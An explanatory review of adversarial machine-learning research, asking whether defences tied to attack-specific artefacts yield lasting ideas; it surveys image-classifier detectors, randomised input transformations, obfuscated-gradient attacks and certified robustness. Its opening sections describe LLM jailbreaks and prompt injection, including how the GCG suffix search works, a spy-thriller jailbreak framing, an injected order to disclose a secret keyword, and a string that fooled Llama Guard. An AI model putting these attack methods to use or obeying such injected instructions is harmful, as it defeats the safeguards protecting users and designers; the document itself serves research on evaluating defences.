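# Do defences built on attack-specific artefacts produce lasting ideas or only an arms race in adversarial machine learning?

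## What an attack artefact is, and what the two sides claim

Adversarial machine learning is the study of inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail, and of ways to prevent such failures. It grew into a busy field after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that tiny changes to a picture could make a neural network mislabel it. Many of the defences proposed since then work by detecting or disrupting a trace that a known attack leaves in its inputs. Researchers disagree about whether such defences produce lasting ideas. Some argue that they feed an arms race, in which attacks and defences are repeatedly changed to defeat each other, with no lasting gain to either side. Others argue that some of these defences introduce a lasting idea, meaning a method, guarantee or rule of evaluation that people keep using after the original defence has failed or been replaced by a better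 one.

### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial example is an input designed to force a system into a wrong output. The standard case is a photograph of a cat, with changes almost too small for a person to see, that a classifier labels as a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual formal definition, in which x′ is an adversarial example for a natural input x if the system misclassifies x′ and D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D is a measure of distance and ε is a small budget. For images, D is often the largest change to any single pixel.

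Finding such an image is fairly easy for an attacker who can see inside the classifier. Pixel values are continuous, so the attacker can compute which small change to each pixel raises the classifier's error, take a step that way, pull the result back inside the budget and repeat. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write one step as

x_{i+1} = Proj(x_i + α · normalize(∇L(x_i, y)))

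Here L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y. Its gradient ∇L gives the direction of steepest increase, α sets the step size, and Proj brings the perturbed input back within the budget.

Language models brought jailbreaks and prompt injections. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes them by whose intentions the attacker works against. In a jailbreak, the user works against the model's designer to get an answer the model was meant to refuse. One successful prompt presented a request for dangerous instructions as research for a spy thriller. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user by planting instructions in material that the model reads on the user's behalf. In the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Kolter (2023) gave the example of a user who asks a model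 to summarise some text from the internet without revealing a secret keyword, when the text contains an order to ignore everything else and disclose the keyword. Kolter added that GPT-4 resisted that simple wording, but that people could get round its resistance by hand fairly easily.

### The GCG suffix

Until 2023, people wrote most jailbreaks by trial and error. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, automated the process with the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm. GCG leaves the harmful request unchanged and appends about 20 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads). Such attacks are called suffix attacks.

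The search aims at the opening of the reply. If x is the request together with the suffix, and x* is a phrase such as "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", the loss is

L(x) = −log p(x* | x)

which is low when the model is likely to begin its answer with x*. A model that has begun by agreeing, the team found, usually carries on and complies.

In Kolter's account, the suffix starts as a row of exclamation marks. At each step, the algorithm uses gradients to estimate roughly how much the loss would fall if each token in the vocabulary were placed at each position in the suffix. The estimate is unreliable because swapping a whole token is a large jump, so the algorithm uses it only to make a shortlist (256 candidates per position in the main experiments). It then picks 512 single-token swaps at random from the shortlist, runs the model on each one and keeps the best. Five hundred steps take about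 256,000 trial runs for one suffix on one model.

Zou and colleagues reported their results as attack success rates, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the forbidden behaviour. Suffixes built for one request at a time worked on 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna-7B and 56 of the same 100 to Llama-2-7B-Chat, both open models. The team also optimised individual suffixes to work across 25 requests and several open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots. Counted as the share of requests for which at least one suffix in a small set worked, the success rate was 86.6% on GPT-3.5 and 46.9% on GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude 2.

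A typical suffix looks like a jumble of word fragments, brackets and scraps of code, because the loss doesn't reward readable text and the algorithm can pick any token in the vocabulary.

### Threat models, static attacks and adaptive attacks

A threat model states what the attacker wants and knows, what they may change, and what resources they have. For an image classifier, the attacker might want any wrong label, know every weight in the network, and be allowed to alter each pixel by at most ε. Carlini and colleagues insist on a threat model because without one nobody can say what result would refute a defence. An attacker who defeats a defence with larger changes than its threat model allows has learned something useful about the system, but has not broken the defence.

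In a white-box setting, the attacker knows every part of the defended system. In a grey-box setting, some parts stay hidden, such as a filter that screens prompts before they reach the model. Most academic work assumes the white-box setting, in line with Kerckhoffs' nineteenth-century principle that a system's security should not depend on keeping its design secret. The principle allows a small secret that the defender can easily replace, such as an encryption key. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) think the white-box standard is too strict for language models, because their owners often keep the parameters private. They point out that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID owe much of their security to this kind of secrecy.

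A static attack is one that existed before the defence and that a tester reuses unchanged, such as a saved list of prompts that worked on an older model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence has been completely specified, using knowledge of the defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender changes the defence, the attacker may respond to the new version.

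Kolter's talk gives a simple example. He did not think the companies his team had warned about GCG had done anything except add a regular expression, a text-matching rule, for the exact string that had appeared in a news article. The rule looks like a perfect defence in a static test, which replays the published string, but an adaptive attacker runs the search again and gets a different string.

A non-adaptive attack can easily be mistaken for an adaptive one. Nasr and colleagues complain that researchers often run GCG unchanged against a new defence and treat the result as a serious test. GCG optimises a new suffix each time, but its objective is not tailored to the defence, so the test is not adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues had already found the same habit in papers on image defences, which reused, without changes, attacks adapted to earlier defences.

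### A test for artefacts

An attack artefact is a property of a known attack's inputs that this attack, or a different one, can succeed without. The test is whether the attack still works after the attacker removes the property.

Gibberish is an artefact by this test. People wrote jailbreaks in plain English before GCG existed, and the spy-thriller prompt is readable. Even GCG's search sometimes produces meaningful words, such as "now write oppositely", a phrase Kolter mentions that jailbreakers had already discovered by hand. Jain and colleagues say only that unreadability helps the defender "when it is present".

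A jailbreak has to make the model do the forbidden thing, but its prompt doesn't have to be unreadable. A filter that blocks unreadable prompts is therefore an artefact-based defence, meaning one that detects, removes or trains against an artefact. A filter that checks the model's answer and blocks bomb-making instructions is not artefact-based, because an attacker who wants those instructions gains nothing without them. Such a filter can still fail to recognise the instructions. On the day Meta released Llama Guard, a language model built to judge whether content is safe, Kolter's group ran GCG on it and found a string that made it label a request for bomb-making instructions as safe.

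Some artefacts are harder to notice than gibberish. One is the small limit on pixel changes in the definition of an adversarial example. A real attacker doesn't have to stay within that limit, but it is hard to notice as an artefact because it looks like part of the problem itself. Jain and colleagues observe that an attacker facing a classifier hardened against small pixel changes would probably switch to another kind of change to the image.

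The test's result can also depend on the attacker's tools, which is a weakness. When Jain and colleagues used GCG to search for suffixes that were both fluent and effective, they had difficulty getting both. Jailbreaks in general do not need to be unreadable, but in 2023 an attacker who relied on GCG could not easily avoid unreadable suffixes. How long a defence based on unreadability lasts therefore depends on how soon someone builds a better search algorithm.

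### The critics' argument

The complaint is older than language models. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a work on an earlier family of classifiers, describes a "reactive" arms race in which designer and adversary each respond to the other's last move, and objects that reactive defences do not anticipate the next generation of vulnerabilities. *Wild Patterns* (2017) uses spam filtering to illustrate the same cycle. Different authors supply different parts of the argument against artefact-based defences. Put together, it runs:

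1. The defence relies on a property P of the inputs that a known attack produces.
2. P is incidental, so an attack can succeed without it.
3. The attacker moves after the defender and knows how the defence works.
4. The attacker therefore builds an attack without P, and the defence fails.
5. The failed defence leaves nothing for later work to build on.

The first two steps are factual claims about each defence. The third applies Kerckhoffs' principle, and anyone who considers grey-box security a reasonable goal will accept it only in part. The fourth also assumes that the attacker can do without P.

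Many published defences have failed. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen image-era defences from leading conferences, although almost every one had come with an adaptive evaluation by its own authors. Nasr and colleagues bypassed twelve language-model defences in 2025. Both groups chose defences of many different designs, so their results are better evidence that defences in general tend to fail than that reliance on artefacts causes the failures.

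The last step is the contested one. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) come closest to stating it directly in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They write that a decade of ad-hoc defences "ultimately proved ineffective, thus not providing a solid foundation for future work", and that research on language models risks "treading water" in the same way. But they blame researchers for chasing benchmark numbers without rigorous evaluation, which is a different fault from relying on an artefact. Kolter likewise sees little or no progress on images in ten years. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) adds that the problems of the language-model era are less clearly defined and harder to solve and evaluate than the old ones. That would explain slow progress whatever kind of defence people built.

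A broken defence may still contain a sound idea. A defence usually combines several things, including a guess about why the attack works, a mechanism based on that guess, and a way of measuring success. An attack can defeat the whole defence even if one of these parts is sound. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they targeted, but they say explicitly that they are not claiming the underlying techniques "hold no merit whatsoever". They accept that some versions may improve robustness, and ask only that anyone who claims this support it with a strong adaptive test.

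The demand for adaptive tests is a lasting idea that came from earlier failures. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences with an adaptive evaluation rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But even lasting ideas can lapse, and Nasr and colleagues judge that researchers working on language-model defences have largely dropped the practice. They also judge that adaptive evaluation in this area is now worse than it was for image classifiers a decade earlier.

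### The reply

Supporters of this work reply that research on attacks against language models is young and that the attacks themselves are still immature. Nobody can yet say which defences will matter, so a weak defence may be worth studying for what it reveals. Jain and colleagues make this case for text, where attacks are still poorly understood.

How far a field's youth can excuse a defence depends on the area. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, considers the claim that defences are premature while researchers are still mapping the threats. Like Jain and colleagues' argument, this claim assumes that the field is young, but it recommends fewer defences for now, whereas they recommend studying them. Zhang accepts that some areas may be at such an early stage but doubts that adversarial examples are among them, because years of work have sorted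 the attacks into clear categories. Across the works cited by 16 survey papers, Zhang counted 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defence papers. The gap widened between 2017 and 2022, whereas one would expect it to close as a field leaves its exploratory phase. The counts depend on what the survey writers chose to cite, so they are only a rough guide to the whole literature.

Zhang also suggests why defences may look more disposable than they are. A claim to defend a system is in effect universal, so one counterexample refutes it, while a claim to attack a system needs only one success. Researchers then tend to remember an attack as a discovery about how models behave, even after the exploit has stopped working, and a defence as a temporary repair.

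### Three measures of lasting value

To tell a lasting idea from a move in an arms race, we can ask whether the defence holds under adaptive attack, whether later researchers reused its idea, and whether it is useful in deployment.

For adaptive attack, the relevant figure is the success rate of the strongest known attack within the defence's own threat model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner advise testers to run many attacks and count the best one for each input, since an attacker needs only one that works. Even then a low rate proves less than it seems to. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues set out the logic with bounds. Let δ* be the largest change in a model's output that any permitted attack could cause. Then

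δ_attack ≤ δ* ≤ δ_certificate

Running an attack gives a lower bound on the damage that attacks can do. An upper bound requires a certificate, which is a proof that no attack within a stated threat model can change the system's decision on a given input. Without a certificate, saying that a defence "holds" means only that nobody has broken it yet.

Researchers disagree about how much computation to allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues think a defence has value if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs, given that GCG already needs five to six orders of magnitude more than an attack on an image classifier. Nasr and colleagues are unimpressed by a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours. They set no tight limit on the computation their attackers may use, so a defence that meets Jain and colleagues' standard can still fail theirs.

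Reuse means that later researchers used a defence's method, guarantee or way of testing in their own work. A paper that cites a defence only to break it again does not count.

A defence's usefulness in deployment depends on how much it burdens ordinary users and which attackers it faces. The text-matching rule that Kolter described would fail any adaptive test and offers no reusable idea, but it would stop the many people who were pasting in a string from the news. Strong defences can also be impractical. Zou and colleagues note that the best defences for image classifiers are almost never used in practice because they are slow, reduce accuracy on normal images and cover only a narrow range of attacks. Kolter also recalls that ChatGPT would, for a time, begin an answer and then withdraw it. He guessed, but could not confirm, that OpenAI had added a moderation model and then removed it because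 it interfered with normal use. Outsiders often have to guess because companies have little reason to publish the details of their protections, and Zhang warns that some working defences may therefore be missing from the academic record.

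## Detectors of adversarial images

By 2016, researchers had proposed many ways to make classifiers label adversarial images correctly, and most had failed. Some researchers tried instead to detect adversarial images and reject them, which looked easier. A face-recognition system could then send a suspicious picture to a person to check. These researchers assumed that adversarial images differ statistically from natural ones, even when people cannot see the difference.

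Much of the testing used two sets of small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as aeroplanes and trucks.

### Three ways to detect an adversarial image

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis. This technique rewrites each image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, the principal components, ordered by how much the training images vary along them. The last components account for almost none of the variation. If U holds the components and Σ their variances, an image x (minus the average training image) has the coefficients

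z = Σ^(−1/2) Uᵀ x

The factor Σ^(−1/2) divides each coefficient by its usual spread, which puts them all on the same scale. The detector computes the variance of the late coefficients (the 700th to the 784th on MNIST) and flags the image if that variance is high.

Hendrycks and Gimpel scored this detector by the chance that it gives a random adversarial image a higher value than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 100% on three datasets against a simple one-step attack, and between 92.4% and 100% against an attack that takes many small steps. They also tried to evade the detector with an attack that penalised unusual variances. That attack produced no adversarial MNIST digits and failed on 92% of the CIFAR-10 images they tried. Even so, they warned that future attacks might bypass all their detectors, and recommended combining several.

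Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, began with a geometric idea. They assumed that natural images lie on a thin surface within the space of all possible images, and that an attack pushes an image off it. To estimate how far off, they used the last hidden layer of the classifier, φ(x), which is the network's internal description of an image just before it chooses a label. If the network gives x the label t, and X_t is the set of training images with that label, the density score is

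K(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ_{s ∈ X_t} exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ²)

where σ controls how quickly a training image's contribution falls with distance. A low score means that x does not resemble the other images with its label.

Their other signal came from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network. They ran each image through the network 50 times with dropout on and measured how much the predictions varied. A detector combining both signals scored 92.6% on MNIST and 85.5% on CIFAR-10, by the measure Hendrycks and Gimpel used.

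One of the paper's own results suggested that the dropout signal was an artefact. The variation rose for 83.4% of CIFAR-10 images when an iterative attack stopped as soon as the label changed, but for only 4.0% when the same attack kept going. The density score still fell for 98.8% of the images in the longer attack, so the combined detector still worked. But an attacker could reverse the dropout signal by running the attack for longer.

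Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small detector network to a middle layer of a classifier and trained the detector to distinguish natural images from adversarial versions of them. On CIFAR-10, it was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. Feinman and colleagues objected that a detector trained on known attacks might be vulnerable to modified ones.

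Metzen and colleagues had already tested an attacker who knew the detector. This attacker reduced the detector's accuracy to roughly chance level while keeping the classifier's accuracy below 30%. After they retrained the detector against such attackers, its accuracy stayed above 70%, at least against their own attack.

### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including these. They considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

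- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector and all its parameters.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but not its parameters or exact training data. This attacker builds a similar detector, evades that one and hopes the images also evade the original.

The zero-knowledge test should have been easy, but six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers had believed. Many designers had tested against weak attacks, whereas Carlini and Wagner used a strong one that searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Feinman and colleagues' detector relies on adversarial images having lower density scores than the originals, but on CIFAR-10 this attack gave them higher scores 80% of the time. Another detector, which applied a statistical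 test to whole batches of images, could not distinguish even 10,000 adversarial CIFAR-10 images from natural ones.

For the perfect-knowledge test, Carlini and Wagner measured how much an attacker had to change an image, using the straight-line distance between the original and altered pixel values. A useful detector should force the attacker to make much larger changes.

| Detector | Dataset | Result when the attacker ignores it | Average change needed, without and with the detector |
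|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 98.5% detected | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network | MNIST | 98% detected | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Network on a middle layer (Metzen and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 81% detected, with 28% of natural images wrongly flagged | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Density score (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | Effective (no rate given) | 2.05 → 3.81 |
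| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | MNIST | 75% detected | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Dropout (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 95% detected | About five times larger, at 1.1 |

The perfect-knowledge attacker defeated all ten detectors. On MNIST, the changes needed to beat the density and dropout detectors were large enough that people might begin to notice them. On CIFAR-10, the altered images still looked the same as the originals, even when the attack had to beat dropout. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless called dropout the only defence they had not completely broken, and they considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

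Attackers with limited knowledge often succeeded too. An attacker who had trained a copy of the extra-class classifier on different data fooled the original 98% of the time, with changes to the images only 4% larger than those needed without the defence.

The result for Metzen and colleagues' detector is less complete than it appears in the table. Carlini and Wagner describe training the detector only on a fixed set of adversarial images, and Metzen and colleagues had already shown that this version fails. Carlini and Wagner do not report an attack on the retrained version.

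### The blank border of MNIST

Carlini and Wagner also explained why detection with principal components had worked so well on MNIST. The digits are centred, so nearly all the pixels around the edge are zero in every natural image. The last principal components consist mostly of these border pixels, and the last 74 together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variation in the training set. A typical attack makes some border pixels slightly grey, which the detector picks up.

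Hendrycks and Gimpel reported that, for every MNIST image made with the one-step attack, the variance was more than ten billion standard deviations above the average for natural images. The blank border would explain this figure, because dividing by a spread of almost zero turns even a faint grey pixel into a huge coefficient.

The grey border is an artefact, because an attacker can change the label without touching those pixels. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks restricted to the earlier components still worked and evaded the detector.

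They found no detectable difference in the principal components on CIFAR-10, where Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported scores of at least 92.8%, probably because the two teams used different attacks. If so, the CIFAR-10 signal was also an artefact, but of the cruder attacks of 2016.

### Adding the detector to the loss

To attack an unprotected classifier, Carlini and Wagner solve

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

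The first term keeps the new image x′ close to the original x. The loss ℓ is low when the classifier gives x′ the label the attacker wants, and the constant c balances the two aims. For the density detector, they add a penalty:

minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ_det(x′))

ℓ_det(x′) = max(−log K(x′) − τ, 0)

They set τ to the median of −log K among the training images, so the penalty disappears once x′ looks at least as typical as half of them. In practice, they first find an image that fools the classifier, then adjust it until it also passes the detector.

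The detector is differentiable too, so the attacker can still follow the gradient in small steps, as against an unprotected classifier. Carlini states this as a rule in the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*: "If you can train your model, you can attack your model." The gradient of the combined loss shows how a tiny change to each pixel affects both the label and the detector's score. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers that, unlike text, can be adjusted in small steps, so the attacker can usually change the label and evade the detector at the same time.

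The method can still fail if the attacker writes the penalty badly. The dropout detector caught 60% of the adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it. The values in their loss varied so widely that no single constant c could balance them. They then made many copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of parts switched off, and searched for an image that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the detector was robust. Hendrycks and Gimpel's failure to evade their own detector was misleading in the same way.

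### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

These attacks each defeated a particular detector, so they left open whether a better one might work. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that one can turn any detector that is robust at distance ε into a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2 and never rejects an image. A detector here either labels an image or rejects it. It is robust at distance ε on a natural image x if it labels x correctly and, for every image within ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

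The classifier runs the detector on a possibly altered image x̂ and uses the label if the detector gives one. If the detector rejects x̂, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

To see why this works, suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂.

1. The search always finds something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
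2. Any image x′ that the search finds is close to x, because d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε.
3. The detector accepts x′ and is robust within ε of x, so it must give x′ the correct label.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a slow detector robust at ε. Detection's advantage is therefore only a factor of two in distance.

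Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors, comparing each one's claimed accuracy at ε with that of the best known classifier at ε/2. Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier far better than any that existed. For example, the claimed accuracy of one CIFAR-10 detector was 75% at a distance of 2.9, but the best classifier reached only 30% at half that distance. The claims for the principal-component detector on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, implied 76% accuracy, compared with 30% for the best classifier. Tramèr thought it much more likely that these figures were wrong than that the researchers had made a huge breakthrough in classification without noticing, since most of them had tested only fixed attacks.

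The theorem does not prove that robust detection is impossible, or that any particular claim is false. The classifier it constructs may be too slow to use, because searching every nearby image is intractable for a neural network. A fast, robust detector could therefore exist without yielding a fast, robust classifier. Tramèr's scepticism also depends on his judgement that a shortage of data, not computing power, limits robust classifiers, for which he cites evidence but no proof. If he is right, even a slow classifier with such high accuracy would be surprising.

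The proof also needs a distance measure that obeys the inequality in step 2. The usual measure for an adversarial patch, a visible sticker placed on part of an image, does not obey it. The theorem does not count against a detector whose designers claim only that it catches a fixed list of attacks. That is a much weaker claim, though such a detector might still be useful.

### What outlived the detectors

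Carlini and Wagner ended with rules for testing a defence. Researchers should use the strongest known attacks, show that an attacker who knows the defence still fails, and test on more than MNIST. They should also publish their code, which the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done. Researchers who propose a detector should report how many adversarial images it catches when it wrongly flags 1% of natural images, because a detector that stops every attack is useless if it also rejects a third of natural images.

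The idea of combining several signals also survived. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) lists later detectors built this way. But a combination has to pass the same tests, and an attacker can add more than one penalty to a loss.

Researchers did not always follow the rules. In 2024, IEEE S&P, a leading computer security conference, accepted a paper on Sabre, a defence that cleans up an image before it reaches the classifier. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, points out that some of the paper's results were impossible. Sabre's designers reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST against an attacker who could change every pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. That attacker can turn every digit into the same grey square, so no classifier can classify more than one in ten correctly. Sabre also appeared to become more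 accurate under attack.

Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, showed that a bug in the test code explained Sabre's apparent robustness. The code replaced Sabre's real gradient with a poor estimate, which misdirected the attack. When Carlini removed the replacement, Sabre's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. The designers revised the defence three times, and on CIFAR-10 he defeated each revision with a similarly small change to the attack. They told him that they had never meant Sabre to resist future attacks, only those in their paper.

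The Sabre paper passed review at a top conference without the test that Carlini and Wagner had called for seven years earlier. Reviewers would have caught the problems by following a checklist that was already published. When Carlini gave GPT-4 that checklist and images from the paper, it identified both impossible results. Sabre is not a detector, however, and one badly tested defence cannot show how common such mistakes are.

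Several teams working on new detectors in 2026 did follow the rules. For *Learning to Verify* (2026), the researchers argue that testers should attack each detector directly, and accept that detection can be as hard as robust classification when the attacker knows everything. *GraphRectify* (2026), on moving a detector from one network to another, includes attacks that target the classifier and the detector together. So does *GeoDetect* (2026), on detectors for models that handle both images and text. The attack in *USAD* (2026) has the same form as the 2017 attack on the density score. It looks for small changes δ_i to a batch of images that

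maximise Σ_i L(f(x_i + δ_i), y_i) − STAT(x_1 + δ_1, …, x_N + δ_N)

where L is the classifier's loss and STAT is the detector's score for the whole batch.

These detectors are too new for us to know whether they will hold up. Their designers' own adaptive tests are encouraging, but so were those of most defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke. Failed attacks by other researchers would be stronger evidence. Meanwhile, anyone can apply Tramèr's check by comparing a detector's claimed accuracy with that of the best classifier at half the distance.

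## Random noise and input transformations for images

By late 2017, several research groups were trying to neutralise adversarial images instead of detecting them. Their defences altered every incoming picture, hoping to spoil the attacker's changes while leaving the subject recognisable. Other researchers broke most of the best-known defences within months. A related technique, which adds random noise to a picture many times and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions, became the basis of a mathematical guarantee that people still use and extend in 2026.

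### Resizing, rebuilding and adding noise

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested five ways of altering an image. Three were everyday operations: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, and JPEG compression. The other two rebuilt the image. Total variation minimisation drops random pixels and fills the gaps as smoothly as it can. Image quilting replaces each small patch with a similar patch from a database of clean images, so the result contains no pixels that the attacker altered.

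The two rebuilding methods did best against four standard attacks, especially when the classifier had also trained on rebuilt images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes a drawback of each. Total variation minimisation has to solve an optimisation problem for every image, and quilting makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection* (2018) calls this loss of accuracy the biggest obstacle for most defences of this type.

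*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes a defence that enlarges a 299 × 299 pixel image to a random size of up to 330 × 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a blank 331 × 331 frame. There are 12,528 possible combinations of size and position. The method needs no retraining and little extra computation. Combined with a classifier trained on adversarial images, it came second in the defence track of a contest at the NIPS machine-learning conference, according to the organisers' report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018).

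Two other papers used random noise. *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2017) added noise before each convolution layer of a network and combined the predictions from many runs. *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification* (Cao and Gong, 2017) took a vote among the labels the network gives to points in a small cube around the image.

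All these defences depend on the same artefact, which is the fragility of a perturbation optimised against one fixed model. An attack that takes many small steps can fit its perturbation so closely to one network that a slight shift stops it working. Xie and colleagues placed 330×330-pixel images in a 331×331 frame, which allows only four positions, and found that perturbations from many-step attacks transferred poorly even among those four. Cao and Gong found that adversarial images lay close to the boundary between two labels, and that the cube around such an image overlapped substantially with the region of the correct label. A small random change therefore had a good chance of restoring that label.

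An attacker can make an attack less fragile by searching for a perturbation that works at every position in the frame, or by pushing the image further past the decision boundary.

### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). All nine claimed to resist white-box attackers, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partially, each within its own threat model. The other two used adversarial training, and the team could not reduce their claimed robustness.

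A defence obfuscates gradients when its design leaves the attacker without a useful gradient, even though adversarial images still exist. Standard attacks then fail because they step in the wrong direction. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner describe three ways in which this happens:

- Shattered gradients come from operations that have no usable derivative, such as the rounding in JPEG compression.
- Stochastic gradients come from randomness. The gradient for one random resizing may mislead the attacker about the next.
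- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation, in which the gradient shrinks towards zero or grows out of control.

Against randomness, the team used Expectation over Transformation. Athalye and others had introduced this method in July 2017, a few months before these defences appeared, to make adversarial images that survive rotation and rescaling. The attacker tries to raise the average loss over all the random transformations t that the defence might apply. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from k random draws:

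∇ E_t[L(t(x), y)] = E_t[∇L(t(x), y)] ≈ (1/k) · Σ_{i=1}^{k} ∇L(t_i(x), y)

Each draw's gradient combines a part peculiar to that draw with a part common to all the draws. When the attacker averages the gradients, the peculiar parts tend to cancel, leaving mostly the common part, which points towards changes that fool the classifier under most transformations. Ten draws per step were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The attacker must compute ten gradients per step instead of one, but Athalye, Carlini and Wagner do not count a slower attack as greater robustness.

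JPEG compression needs a different attack. If g is the compression, then g(x) looks almost the same as x, so the derivative of g should be close to that of a function that returns its input unchanged. The attacker runs the image through the real g, computes the classifier's gradient at g(x), and applies it to x as if g were not there. The direction is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. The team combined the two techniques against quilting and total variation minimisation, which are both random and non-differentiable.

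| Defence | Dataset | Accuracy under the designers' own attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input transformations (Guo and colleagues) | ImageNet | Over 60% for the strongest | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding, which recodes each pixel value as a row of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which cleans the image with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

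Of the other three, stochastic activation pruning fell to 0% accuracy and a detector fell to 5%. Defense-GAN was partly broken, keeping 55% accuracy on MNIST.

The designers of the random defences had considered white-box attackers. Xie and colleagues tested an attack on a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and dismissed an attack on many more as "computationally impossible". The attackers in the 2018 study made it practical by averaging over fresh random draws, and it succeeded even when they counted only images that the classifier mislabelled in all ten trials. Guo and colleagues had credited their success to the attacker's ignorance of the random choices, but the 2018 attackers did not know those choices either, only the distribution they came from.

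The study also listed symptoms that should make a researcher suspect obfuscated gradients: one-step attacks beat many-step attacks, attacks without access to the network beat attacks with it, random guessing finds adversarial images that gradient-based attacks miss, larger permitted changes don't help the attacker, or an attacker with no limit on changes still sometimes fails. Anyone can run these checks on a new defence without inventing an attack for it, so they are more reusable than the nine defences' scores.

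### A guarantee from differential privacy

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used noise in a defence that comes with a proof. Differential privacy is a standard for computing statistics from a database without revealing much about any single record. The computation includes enough randomness that changing one record barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A random scoring procedure A meets the standard if, for any two images x and x′ within a set distance and any set S of possible outputs,

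P(A(x) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x′) ∈ S) + δ

Here ε and δ measure how much the output may change. (This ε is not the budget for pixel changes.) It follows that an attacker who stays within the distance can shift each label's average score only by a factor of e^ε, plus a small allowance for δ. Label k is therefore sure to keep its lead if

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max_{i≠k} E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0, for example, the top label's average score must be more than 2.72 times the runner-up's, as it is with scores of 0.75 and 0.25.

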